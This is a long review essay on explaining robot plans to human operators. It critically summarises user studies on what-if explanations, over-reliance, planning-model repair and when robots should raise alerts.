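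The researchers developed the method to explain plans and have not tested whether it helps people find mistakes. They did ask 20 people to explain in their own words why an extra constraint made a plan worse or impossible, and found that people point to parts of the problem that could be removed, as the method does.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes a program that helps locate the obstacle when no plan exists for a problem. The program finds waypoints that any plan would have to pass, divides the problem at those points and reports the first stretch that cannot be completed. If a rover's route fails between the second and third waypoints, the operator can start by checking the map and battery figures for that stretch.

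### Errors that allow too much

The missing zero in the ambulance's capacity made a good plan impossible. Overstating a capacity, as with the overloaded fire truck, is more dangerous because the planner then approves a plan that the robots cannot carry out, and the plan may look too normal for the operator to question.

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find and repair flaws in a planning model. The user describes a state that should never occur, and the planner searches for a plan that reaches it. If it finds one, the model is flawed, and the plan shows how the flaw leads to the forbidden state. The program then looks for the fewest changes to the robots' possible actions that would make this state unreachable.

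An operator could do part of this with ordinary what-if queries. Before a mission, it would take a minute to ask, "What if a fire truck set up the camp alone?" and "What if a rescue started before the camp was ready?" Both are impossible in a correct model, so if the model allows either one, it contains an error, even if the planner's own plan looks sensible. The operator can ask these questions without first noticing something surprising, so someone who knows the robots well could write a fixed checklist of them in advance.

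Programs can also use plans of this sort to correct the model without the operator. Given some plans that should work and some that should fail, they edit the model until the first group works and the second fails. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested language models with downloadable weights on this task in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. F1 combines the share of the needed corrections that a program makes with the share of its corrections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

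The repaired models still passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% in one of the planning domains. A program can rerun the tests, so a repair that fails them is easy to catch. Language models may therefore be useful for suggesting corrections that the operator checks. If the ambulance can obviously set up the camp and the planner reports that it can't, the operator's what-if query already provides one of the plans that should work.

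### An experiment that could separate the causes

No replication of the CE-MRS study seems to have appeared since 2024. A better test would give some people the figures without the what-if answers, and others the answers without the figures:

| | Figures hidden | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| No what-if answers | The plan alone | The plan, with the entries behind each assignment |
| What-if answers | The new finishing time, or a report that the change is impossible | The same answers, with the entries behind them |

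If people who see the figures repair the model equally well with and without what-if answers, comparing plans adds nothing to the repair, and a good data sheet would be enough. If they do clearly better with the answers, the queries help them find the right figures among many. Running the test with teams of 4 and 20 robots would show whether this benefit grows with the number of entries.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) already uses a design of this kind for a robot arm with a faulty objective. Before people demonstrate the right behaviour, the robot does one of three things: it gives them no guidance, shows them what it would currently do, or names the feature it is unsure about. Every participant goes through all three conditions, so differences in skill between people matter less. In a study with planted errors, each person would need a different scenario in every condition, because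 they would remember the errors they had already found.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who asked what-if questions took a median of 55 minutes and the others took 15, mainly because the planner needed almost two minutes per question. The first group also had to ask at least five questions per household. Any benefit could therefore come from spending longer looking at the schedule. A repair experiment should give everyone the same amount of time and have the planner answer from results computed in advance.

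The scenarios should contain between zero and five errors, without participants knowing how many to expect. There should be as many wrong speeds as wrong capacities, and some of the wrong values should be too high. At the end, each participant would approve or reject the plan, and the researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. They could then run the approved plans in a simulator with the true figures, since an error that delays the camp by a minute matters less than one that sends a truck to a load it cannot lift.

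Such an experiment would need far more than 22 people. The gap between CE-MRS and its baseline was 33 percentage points, but a full explanation and a good list of figures would probably differ by less. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many participants per group, or 44 in each of four groups.

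## Do operators understand more, or only accept more?

Operators who approve more plans after reading explanations may be supervising the robots better or worse, depending on whether the additional plans they approve are sound or faulty. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using ratings of trust and satisfaction.

The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues illustrates this well, because about half of its delivery routes suited the participant's priorities and the rest did not. A participant who called a route the best available was in effect approving it. For a typical participant, the statistical model implies these approval rates:

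| | Suitable routes | Unsuitable routes | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With explanation | 89% | 25% | 57% |

With explanations, people approved more of the right routes and far fewer of the wrong ones, and total approvals fell slightly. A researcher who counted only approvals would have concluded that the explanations discouraged people.

### Ratings, tests and decisions

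Acceptance is easy to measure. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are, how much they trust the system or whether they would like to complain, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The answers matter in their own right because an operator who distrusts a planner may ignore it even when it is right.

Testing understanding takes questions with right and wrong answers, such as what a robot will do in a new situation, which inputs affect its choice, or whether a plan serves a stated goal. Many studies instead have people rate how well they think they understand, and that rating may rise simply because an explanation reads smoothly.

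Researchers can also record what people decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists trust as a common subjective measure and keeps it separate from behaviour, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines two ways in which switching can go wrong. Participants answer first, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. Among the cases where they disagreed at first,

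over-reliance = (switches to a wrong AI answer) / (all wrong AI answers), and

under-reliance = (refusals to switch to a right AI answer) / (all right AI answers).

Operators seldom draw up a whole plan before they see the planner's, so for a robot team it is simpler to measure over-reliance as the share of faulty plans they approve and under-reliance as the share of sound plans they reject. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, explanations cut over-reliance from 56% to 25% and under-reliance from 32% to 11%.

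The explanations also raised people's confidence, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. More confidence is dangerous if people are just as sure of their mistakes, so the researchers combined confidence and correctness into a single score for each answer, from −4 to 4. Confidence raised the score if the answer was right and lowered it if the answer was wrong. The average score rose by 1.72, so people's confidence was better justified.

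### Fewer complaints about an unfavourable result

The user studies of CMAoE measured acceptance. In the first study, Zehtabi and colleagues showed 207 computer science students solutions to the four kinds of problem they had used to time the method. They deliberately chose solutions that treated the participant badly. The students rated their satisfaction and wish to complain from 1 to 5, read one of three replies, and gave both ratings again. One reply was an empty apology, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The others were CMAoE's abstract explanation, which gives only the difference in quality, and its full explanation, which lists every change.

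Their average wish to complain was as follows:

| Problem | Before any reply | After the apology | After the abstract explanation | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Task allocation | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Seating | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Routing | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

Satisfaction moved in the opposite direction. In task allocation, it rose from 1.79 to 2.70 with the abstract explanation and to 2.59 with the full one, and was 1.63 after the apology. It stayed below the midpoint of 3 for all four problems, which is unsurprising because the explanations did not improve the result.

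The apology was a sensible control because any reply might make people feel better, and here it made little difference. Students rated the full explanation itself clearly higher than the abstract one for seating and routing, but about the same for packing and task allocation. Zehtabi and colleagues suspect that the last two problems are simple enough for a short answer.

The paper's counts do not quite add up. If everyone saw two or three scenarios, there should be at least 414 sets of answers, but the paper accounts for only 379, including 34 that the researchers discarded. The missing answers probably don't explain such large and consistent differences.

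A bigger limitation for our purposes is that every solution was optimal, so the students had no mistakes to catch. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the explanations would also have prevented justified complaints. They might well have, because CMAoE takes its figures from the planning model even when the model is wrong.

The students were also in a different position from an operator. Each played someone whose own wish had gone unmet, such as the owner of an item left out of the depot. That person has a good reason to stop complaining after learning that somebody else needed the space more. An operator has no such personal stake and objects on behalf of the mission.

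The researchers asked one question with a right answer, such as what the algorithm was trying to achieve. They used it to discard answers from people who had misunderstood the problem, and did not compare how well people understood the solution after each explanation.

### Comparing plans, or asking what would have to change

In the second study, 40 computer science students and graduates rated either CMAoE's full explanation or a counterfactual explanation from Korikov and Beck's method, which answers a reverse query. Suppose Alice and Bob have beds of the same size, and hers is left out of the depot because she values it at only 2 points while he values his at 4. CMAoE's explanation would be that including Alice's bed would mean removing Bob's, at a loss of 2 points. The counterfactual explanation would be that Alice's bed would have been included if she had valued it at more than 4 points.

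For packing, the wish to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with CMAoE and to 3.81 with the counterfactual explanation, a statistically significant difference. For seating, it fell from 3.27 to about 2.6 with both. Satisfaction with the seating plan also fell slightly, from 3.23 to 3.09 and 3.00 after the two explanations. The paper concludes that people like contrastive explanations at least as much as counterfactual ones. These results fit that conclusion, but the only clear advantage is in packing.

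The study left out task allocation and routing, the two problems closest to those a robot team faces. Korikov and Beck's method could not handle the task allocation problem because people's preferences also appear in that problem's constraints. For routing, the method would have suggested moving the points closer together, which is impossible.

People's preferences may also depend on whether they can act on the explanation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, had 17 people rank explanations of puzzling events in an automated home and office, such as a speaker playing unexpectedly. Participants tended to prefer a plain statement of the cause when time was short, and a counterfactual explanation when they wanted to change the situation and could make the suggested change. They rated the wording of the plain statements much higher (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94) but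 found the content of both types about equally useful (3.53 and 3.65).

This study was small, involved no robots, and recruited people the researchers knew. Still, it suggests operators might answer differently from CMAoE's participants. Alice cannot do much about Bob's bed, but an operator who learns that one more minute would make a plan possible can ask for that minute. Both studies measured people's stated preferences, so neither shows which kind of answer leads to better decisions.

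### When "understanding" is a rating

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 online workers to rate explanations of a single robot's routes. Each worker saw three grid maps with the best route marked, and seven versions of the explanation for each route. They rated how well they understood each version and how much they trusted it to be correct.

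Some versions gave only the robot's moves. Others added a reason, for example that going east led to the shortest route or left the most choices open later. A selective version described only the moves at critical squares, where the best and worst moves lead to clearly different results. At one such square, the robot's expected remaining travel was about 5.7 squares if it went east and 9.7 if it went south. The last version combined all these features.

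People rated their own understanding higher when explanations included reasons, but lower when explanations left out noncritical moves. The researchers had predicted that doing both would raise understanding, but it did not, although people got through the combined version faster than a full list of moves. The paper still concludes that contrastive explanations improve understanding and trust overall.

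The selective version's poor result is odd, because it stated that all other decisions led to equivalent routes, so the missing moves did not affect the journey's length. People may have rated the amount of information rather than their grasp of the route. Chen and colleagues suspect something similar about trust, since a longer explanation can seem better supported even when it is not. If they had hidden the robot's next move and asked people to predict it, we would know whether the shorter text had left them less informed.

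The analysis also treated 2,100 ratings as if they came from separate people, when each participant gave 21, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Since every route was the best one, the experiment could not detect misplaced trust. Liu and colleagues also used ratings to measure how well people understood their home schedules, so the same doubt applies to their finding that understanding tended to improve.

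A laboratory study in Karlsruhe shows how far ratings and test results can diverge. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a program sorted cases into two classes. The task involved no robot, and the inputs were labelled only with letters, so the students could not rely on prior knowledge. For any of ten cases, they could generate sets of ten counterfactual explanations, each a small change to the inputs that would put the case in the other class.

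The groups differed in who controlled the search for these changes. One group had fixed settings, while the program varied the settings at random for another. The third could use sliders to make changes to an input more or less likely, or to exclude the input. Afterwards, everyone had to identify the inputs that mattered, classify new cases, and pick the change most likely to reverse a result.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
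|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The test scores did not differ significantly, but people who controlled the settings with sliders rated their understanding more than a point lower than people with fixed settings. The sliders seem only to have made the task more tiring and people less sure of themselves. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the sliders damaged understanding.

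People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but learned no more. They excluded about a third of the inputs, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to keep the task manageable. Scores were high everywhere, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether counterfactual explanations helped at all.

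The students used these settings to control how the program looked for answers, whereas an operator who asks a what-if question names the alternative to the plan. Choosing the settings is more like tuning the weights α and β in CMAoE. An interface that let operators tune those weights would give them one more thing to learn, and two buttons labelled "fewest changes" and "fastest plan" might serve them better.

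### Predicting what a robot will do

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested understanding outside the laboratory. They placed one robot in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, where it tried to start conversations. It chose whom to address based on how engaged each person seemed and how clearly its camera had detected them. Ninety-two passers-by took a short test on its screen.

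Each person saw a photograph of the robot's latest decision. One group read only what the robot had tried to do. Another also read a reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. The third group read the reason and what the robot would otherwise have done, for example address Person B. Everyone was then asked to predict what the robot would do if an extra person were present. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

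The averages were 0.06 with no reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with both the reason and the what-if sentence. Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved predictions and that adding the what-if sentence cancelled the gain. They suggest that the what-if sentence may have given people too much to take in, or may have led them to think the robot would have preferred to talk to someone else.

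The published averages give weaker support than this suggests. Each group had about 30 people, and each person answered one question. The gap of 0.17 between the first two groups has a standard error of about 0.23, so it would be far from significant in a simple comparison. So would the gap of 0.20 between the second and third groups. If three more of the people who read a reason had answered wrongly, their advantage would have disappeared. The paper's significant results come from a regression, and it does not explain why they are so much stronger than the averages imply.

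The result is still a useful warning. The test question changed the same feature that the what-if sentence mentioned, which should have made the test easier, yet people predicted no better. However, the robot chose which alternative to describe, and its readers may not have cared about Person B. An operator who asks what would happen if the ambulance went to the bomb has a use for the answer. No group in the study could ask their own question, so the study cannot show how much that choice matters.

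### Ships' officers who liked the explanations and still said no

The participants closest to working operators were four experienced ships' officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026). They supervised one simulated eight-metre boat that plans its own manoeuvres to avoid collisions. In four recorded encounters with other ships, the display compared the planned manoeuvre with the original route and one alternative. The officers could pause and rewind the recording before accepting or declining the plan.

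The operators rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to make decisions, and their answers suggested a higher workload. The researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

In all, the officers accepted the planned manoeuvre 12 times and declined it 4 times. Three of the refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. So they could like an explanation and still reject the plan, as a good supervisor should if the plan is bad. But the study doesn't define a right answer for any encounter, and nobody supervised without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved these decisions or changed them at all.

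### Does defending a plan invite over-reliance?

The officers' display shows a possible problem with contrastive explanations. The ship's planner gives each manoeuvre a cost for every objective, such as collision risk or deviation from the route, and picks the lowest total. To explain the choice, the program first collects the objectives

F_exp = {f : f(planned manoeuvre) < f(alternative)},

which are those where the planned manoeuvre has the lower cost. It then reports the one with the biggest advantage. If the alternative stays closer to the route but passes nearer to another ship, the officer reads only about the other ship. The program never mentions an objective on which the alternative is better.

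In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to using contrastive explanations to defend a single recommendation, although Miller's earlier survey supplied much of the case for contrastive explanations. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that the system then uses the explanation to persuade them, giving reasons for that option and against the others. People who don't read the reasons carefully may follow the advice even when it is wrong. Miller cites experiments in which explanations did little to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

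The proposed remedy, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. The user decides which options to examine. In Miller's example, a program narrows seven possible skin conditions down to three, and a doctor who selects one sees which symptoms fit it and which do not. This follows a pattern Miller finds in studies of experts. For instance, the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

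For the two robots with three tasks, such a display could compare the 9-minute plan with the 12-minute plan in which B does tasks 1 and 2. The evidence against the slower plan is that it takes three minutes longer, and the evidence for it is that A would be free after 5 minutes instead of 9. That could matter if another job for A is likely to come up, but a planner that minimises only the makespan does not factor in when A becomes free.

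Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants had to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw the evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices with no answer. The program measured how strongly a feature x supports a price h as

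log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

If 60% of expensive houses are well built but only 20% of other houses are, the ratio for good construction is 3. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so good construction counts as evidence for a high price. A negative logarithm would count as evidence against one.

People who saw the evidence on all three price options made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. This supports Miller, but the task had only three options and no robot. Nobody can read the evidence on every possible plan for a robot team, so the planner still has to propose one. Evidence on each option is more practical for a single disputed decision, such as which vehicle defuses the bomb.

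More recent work gives some support to the worry about recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people did better on the questions the AI got wrong if they had not seen its suggestion. When the AI gave only its answer, expertise helped, but tutors still got 66% of these questions wrong, compared with about 76% for online workers. When the AI gave its reasoning, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

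### What changes when the operator picks the foil

An operator who asks a what-if query already does part of what Miller proposes, because the operator decides which alternative to examine. The answer can also include the advantages of that alternative, as CMAoE's full explanation and those of Sukkerd and colleagues do. StarVis went further in its experiment by letting operators test delays of their own choosing without recommending one, and its one-drone version was associated with better situation awareness.

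The ships' officers would probably welcome this, because three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. The researchers had picked it for them, and one officer pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so comparing a manoeuvre with a slower one is of little use.

But the planner still influences operators who choose the foil, because they see its proposal first and usually compare every alternative with it. Miller's proposal would also let people compare any two alternatives. For example, an operator who already doubts sending the first fire truck to the bomb could compare sending the ambulance with sending the second fire truck. People who ask their own questions also do not reliably find what is wrong. CE-MRS users, for example, accepted many planning models that still contained errors.

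Showing operators evidence they can check for themselves may help here. Researchers working on AI for fact-checking are trying something similar. *Show me the evidence* (2026) measures how often people use an AI's verdict, and how much they trust it, when it comes with evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls such evidence a promising way to reduce over-reliance. For a robot team, the equivalent would be to show the figures behind each claim.

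All of this takes effort, and people don't always like what helps them. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to think about a problem before they could see the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance somewhat, but participants liked it less than ordinary explanations. A designer trying to reduce over-reliance would have picked the wrong display by choosing the one with the highest satisfaction. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and recommends it for consequential decisions where people have time to explore options. That fits an operator checking a plan before the robots leave much better than one who has to redirect a moving truck.

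## Who should start the exchange, the operator or the system?

A what-if query helps only an operator who already suspects something and has time to ask. Suspicion is unreliable even without time pressure, since participants in the CE-MRS experiment misjudged about a quarter of the planning models before they saw any explanation. The system could instead start the exchange with a warning or an unrequested comparison. But it might interrupt at a bad moment, and in the first MIT experiment automated advice left busy operators worse off.

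### When people step in unprompted

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025), 27 people supervised one simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. In each, the robot ran into trouble at a planned point, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could step in once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The session then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

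The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. Experienced participants also chose better waypoints. In one tunnel system, novices and intermediate participants tended to send the robot into the passage that was causing the trouble. The robot did not explore significantly more after a novice intervened than when it was left alone. But novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2). Someone that confident has little reason to ask what would happen if they left the robot alone.

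In the third tunnel system, the robot made an error that looked normal. It kept driving smoothly, but at a junction it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better alone than with human help. The study's design made the error easy to miss, because it came near the end and anyone who had already stepped in never saw it. Still, novices mostly looked for a robot that had stopped or was making no progress, and this one was moving.

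Five experienced participants are too few to draw conclusions about experts in general. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

### What warnings do to attention

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested warnings at Aalborg University with teams of three and six simulated robots. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and excluded one who never intervened. Each person completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, one with warnings and one without for each team size. Every five seconds, a robot began to stray from its route. Six seconds later it either returned by itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it.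 The map always showed the deviation, and in the sessions with warnings an orange icon also appeared in a list beside the map.

With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of stops from two to zero and helped people react to straying robots about 2.1 seconds faster. With three robots, people reacted about a second faster with warnings, but the number of stops did not differ significantly. Warnings made six robots almost as easy to supervise as three, but both team sizes had the same total number of problems, whereas a larger team would probably have more in practice.

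More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to redirect robots, not to watch them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that warnings can make people lose their overview of the team, but they did not test what participants knew about the other robots. Every deviation triggered a warning, so participants lost nothing by waiting for one. An operator who learns to wait for warnings will miss any problem the designer did not anticipate.

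An older experiment had more favourable results. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) added alarms for robot failures to a simulated search for disaster victims. Operators who received all the alarms detected failures faster. They also spotted victims on camera faster, although no alarm signalled victims. The alarms may have freed some of their attention. The alarms did not change the area searched or the number of victims found.

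Interruptions can increase an operator's workload even when performance doesn't drop. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), 39 people watched video from four or nine robots and reported faults. Sometimes they had to break off to answer questions about a faulty robot or type a message to a colleague. They reported about the same share of faults with and without interruptions, but rated their workload higher when interrupted, particularly when they had to type messages. The researchers excluded time spent on interruptions from response times, so the results don't show any delay while people were looking elsewhere. For an operator whose truck is moving, that delay may be the main drawback of an interruption.

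### Alerting when help is likely to be useful

A simple alert follows a fixed rule. For example, a robot might send an alert if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if it explores nothing new for 10 seconds. Few people noticed when a robot was driving smoothly through a tunnel it had already explored, which the second rule should catch. But fixed rules also raise alerts when the robot would soon have recovered, or when the operator can do nothing useful.

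Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a neural network to avoid such alerts. It receives the robot's recent movement and exploration history and a map of nearby obstacles, then estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of carrying on alone. It also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. Learning these two predictions gives the network a better basis for deciding whether to raise an alert, though the predictions themselves do not determine the decision.

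The network learned from 134 simulated missions. It gained a point whenever the robot explored something new and lost one whenever it did not. It also lost a point for an alert that the operator ignored if the robot then managed alone. An alert that led to a helpful intervention earned

r = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the additional area explored. Even a tiny gain earns about 6 points, and no gain can earn more than 11. If Δ is in square metres, 5 earns nearly as much as 50. The network therefore learns to ask where help is likely to achieve something, but has little incentive to wait for the moments when help would achieve most.

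In simulation, robots with the learned alerts explored 232 square metres with expert-like help and 217 with novice-like help, compared with 199 and 190 under the fixed rules. The simulated users responded instantly, which real operators do not. The researchers then had 20 people, mainly novices, supervise one real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's photographs of objects it had detected:

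| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts did significantly better than both alternatives on area and workload, but trust did not differ significantly. Here the alerts saved more attention than they took, because people could check photographs without constantly glancing at the robot.

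The result may not carry over to a team. One robot produced about one alert a minute. If six robots alerted at the same rate, the operator would get an alert every nine or ten seconds, and the network has no mechanism for choosing which robot should wait. Jiang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The operator still has to work out what to change after each alert.

### Explaining an unexpected action

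Another approach is to explain an action when it is likely to surprise the person watching. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) develops this approach for a household robot that chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to put cups in the dishwasher. The robot drives past the cups to open the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door with its hands full.

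For each action a, the program keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the program explains it and adds it to the set, so the same step needs no explanation next time. The explanation gives the circumstances behind the action, such as a closed door, and the steps that will change them.

A survey of 33 people supports explaining surprising actions. Participants read about a robot's odd actions, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Participants rated explanations that named the key circumstances most useful (4.4 out of 5) and those that gave the robot's general goal much less useful (1.6). The researchers ran the program in a simulated household but did not test it with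 users.

For a robot team, a list of expected next actions is a crude model of what the operator expects. If the ambulance drives to the camp as usual but arrives ten minutes late, every action is on the list and the program explains nothing. The program also explains a strange step only once, even if the step is a recurring fault. A better trigger would compare times and assignments with the plan the operator approved.

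### Justifying a changed recommendation

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues came closer to this in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*. In their game, several simulated drones search a maze for buried treasure and recommend a path to a human player, who does the digging. New sensor readings can suddenly change the recommendation. The player is a teammate who receives advice, not an operator who approves a plan, but may be just as puzzled by the change.

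The program assumes that the player still expects the path it last recommended. It calculates D, the difference in expected reward between the old and new paths, and T, the difference in route:

T = sum of γ^d over every square that is on only one of the two paths,

where d is the square's distance from the player and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, two such squares at distances 1 and 2 add 0.75, while two at distances 5 and 6 add less than 0.05. A change right in front of the player therefore matters much more than one further away. The value of a justification is

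V = max(w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T),

with weights that the designer sets. The program justifies the new path only if V exceeds a cost C, which represents the burden of interrupting the player.

Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recorded games and rated how useful a justification would be at various moments. The moments this rule selected averaged 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The rule and the four-turn interval each produced five justifications per game, so the rule's higher rating came from better timing.

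In the main experiment, 91 people played the game online. Some read a comparison of outcomes, such as how many treasures they could expect to find on the new and old paths. Others saw how the odds of finding treasure had changed at places on the map. A control group received the recommendations without justifications.

| Average result | No justification | Outcomes compared | Changed odds shown |
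|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 6.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 71% | 83% | 73% |
| The same, at moments chosen for justification | 49% | 56% | 45% |
| Seconds per move at those moments | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The comparison of outcomes is a short what-if answer that the player did not have to request. People who received it followed the drones more often and, because the drones' advice was good, found more treasure. But they trusted the drones less and spent less time thinking than people who saw the odds. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same display could make people follow bad advice. They recommend showing the evidence when the person is skilled or the robots' advice is less reliable. The recommendation applies to an operator whose job is to catch the planner's mistakes.

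The comparison may also have affected compliance less directly than it seems. On turns chosen for justification, compliance was only seven percentage points higher with the comparison than with no justification, and the paper reports no significant difference between those two groups. The overall gap was nearly 13 points, so much of the extra compliance must have come on turns when the program offered no justification.

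### Opening a ready-made comparison

An alert could include a what-if comparison, so that the operator sees both the problem and a possible response. To raise the alert in time, a program has to predict problems. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this for disaster teams whose robots are often out of radio contact. The program represents each robot's instructions as a chart of activities and the conditions for moving between them. When a robot returns with new information, the program simulates the whole team many times from the latest known situation. It then counts how often an event the operator wanted to know about, such as a failed task, occurs in the simulations, and raises an alert if the event is likely enough.

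Suppose this program is watching the two robots with three tasks. Robot A finishes task 1 after 4 minutes and starts task 3, but rubble means that task 3 will take it 12 minutes instead of 5. Robot B will be free at minute 5 and needs 9 minutes for the same task. The alert could open this comparison:

| Choice | Task 3 ends |
|---|---|
| Leave task 3 with A | Minute 16 |
| Give task 3 to B at minute 5 | Minute 14 |

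The display should also show the 12-minute estimate, because an operator who can see the rubble on camera may know that the estimate is wrong. The comparison needs an expiry time too. Without one, an operator who returns to an old alert could approve a change that no longer helps. For example, if B has to start the task from the beginning, handing it over at minute 7 saves no time, since B would also finish at minute 16.

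To limit alerts, the program could apply the rule from the treasure game and interrupt only if the time saved outweighs the interruption. It should also let the operator change the suggested alternative. Otherwise the operator can only accept or reject the planner's alternative, which may not be the one that matters.

Nobody seems to have tested this complete design with operators of a robot team. The closest study is *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* by Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024), which tests a multi-robot alert system that estimates risks by simulation and suggests new task assignments. Supervisors who used it made better and faster decisions, and their missions went better. These results are encouraging, but they reflect the system as a whole, and suggesting an assignment differs from comparing two plans.

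Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, propose something closer to a what-if alert. In an earlier headset study, people searching for mines with one simulated drone had trouble noticing changes outside their field of view. In their design, a spoken cue directs the person to a marked place, and the display alternates between the old and new odds of finding a mine there. The researchers suggest raising these alerts only when the recommended path changes, because people stop responding to explanations that appear too often. They built a prototype but report no test of it.

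Even a system that times its alerts well can miss problems if its planning model is wrong. If the model overstates how much a fire truck can carry, the simulated truck lifts a load that the real one can't, and no alert appears. During a mission, a program can catch some of these errors by comparing its predictions with what the robots do, for example when a vehicle drives at a tenth of its listed speed. Before the robots leave, the program has no robot behavior to check its predictions against, so the operator has to start the exchange, preferably from a fixed checklist.
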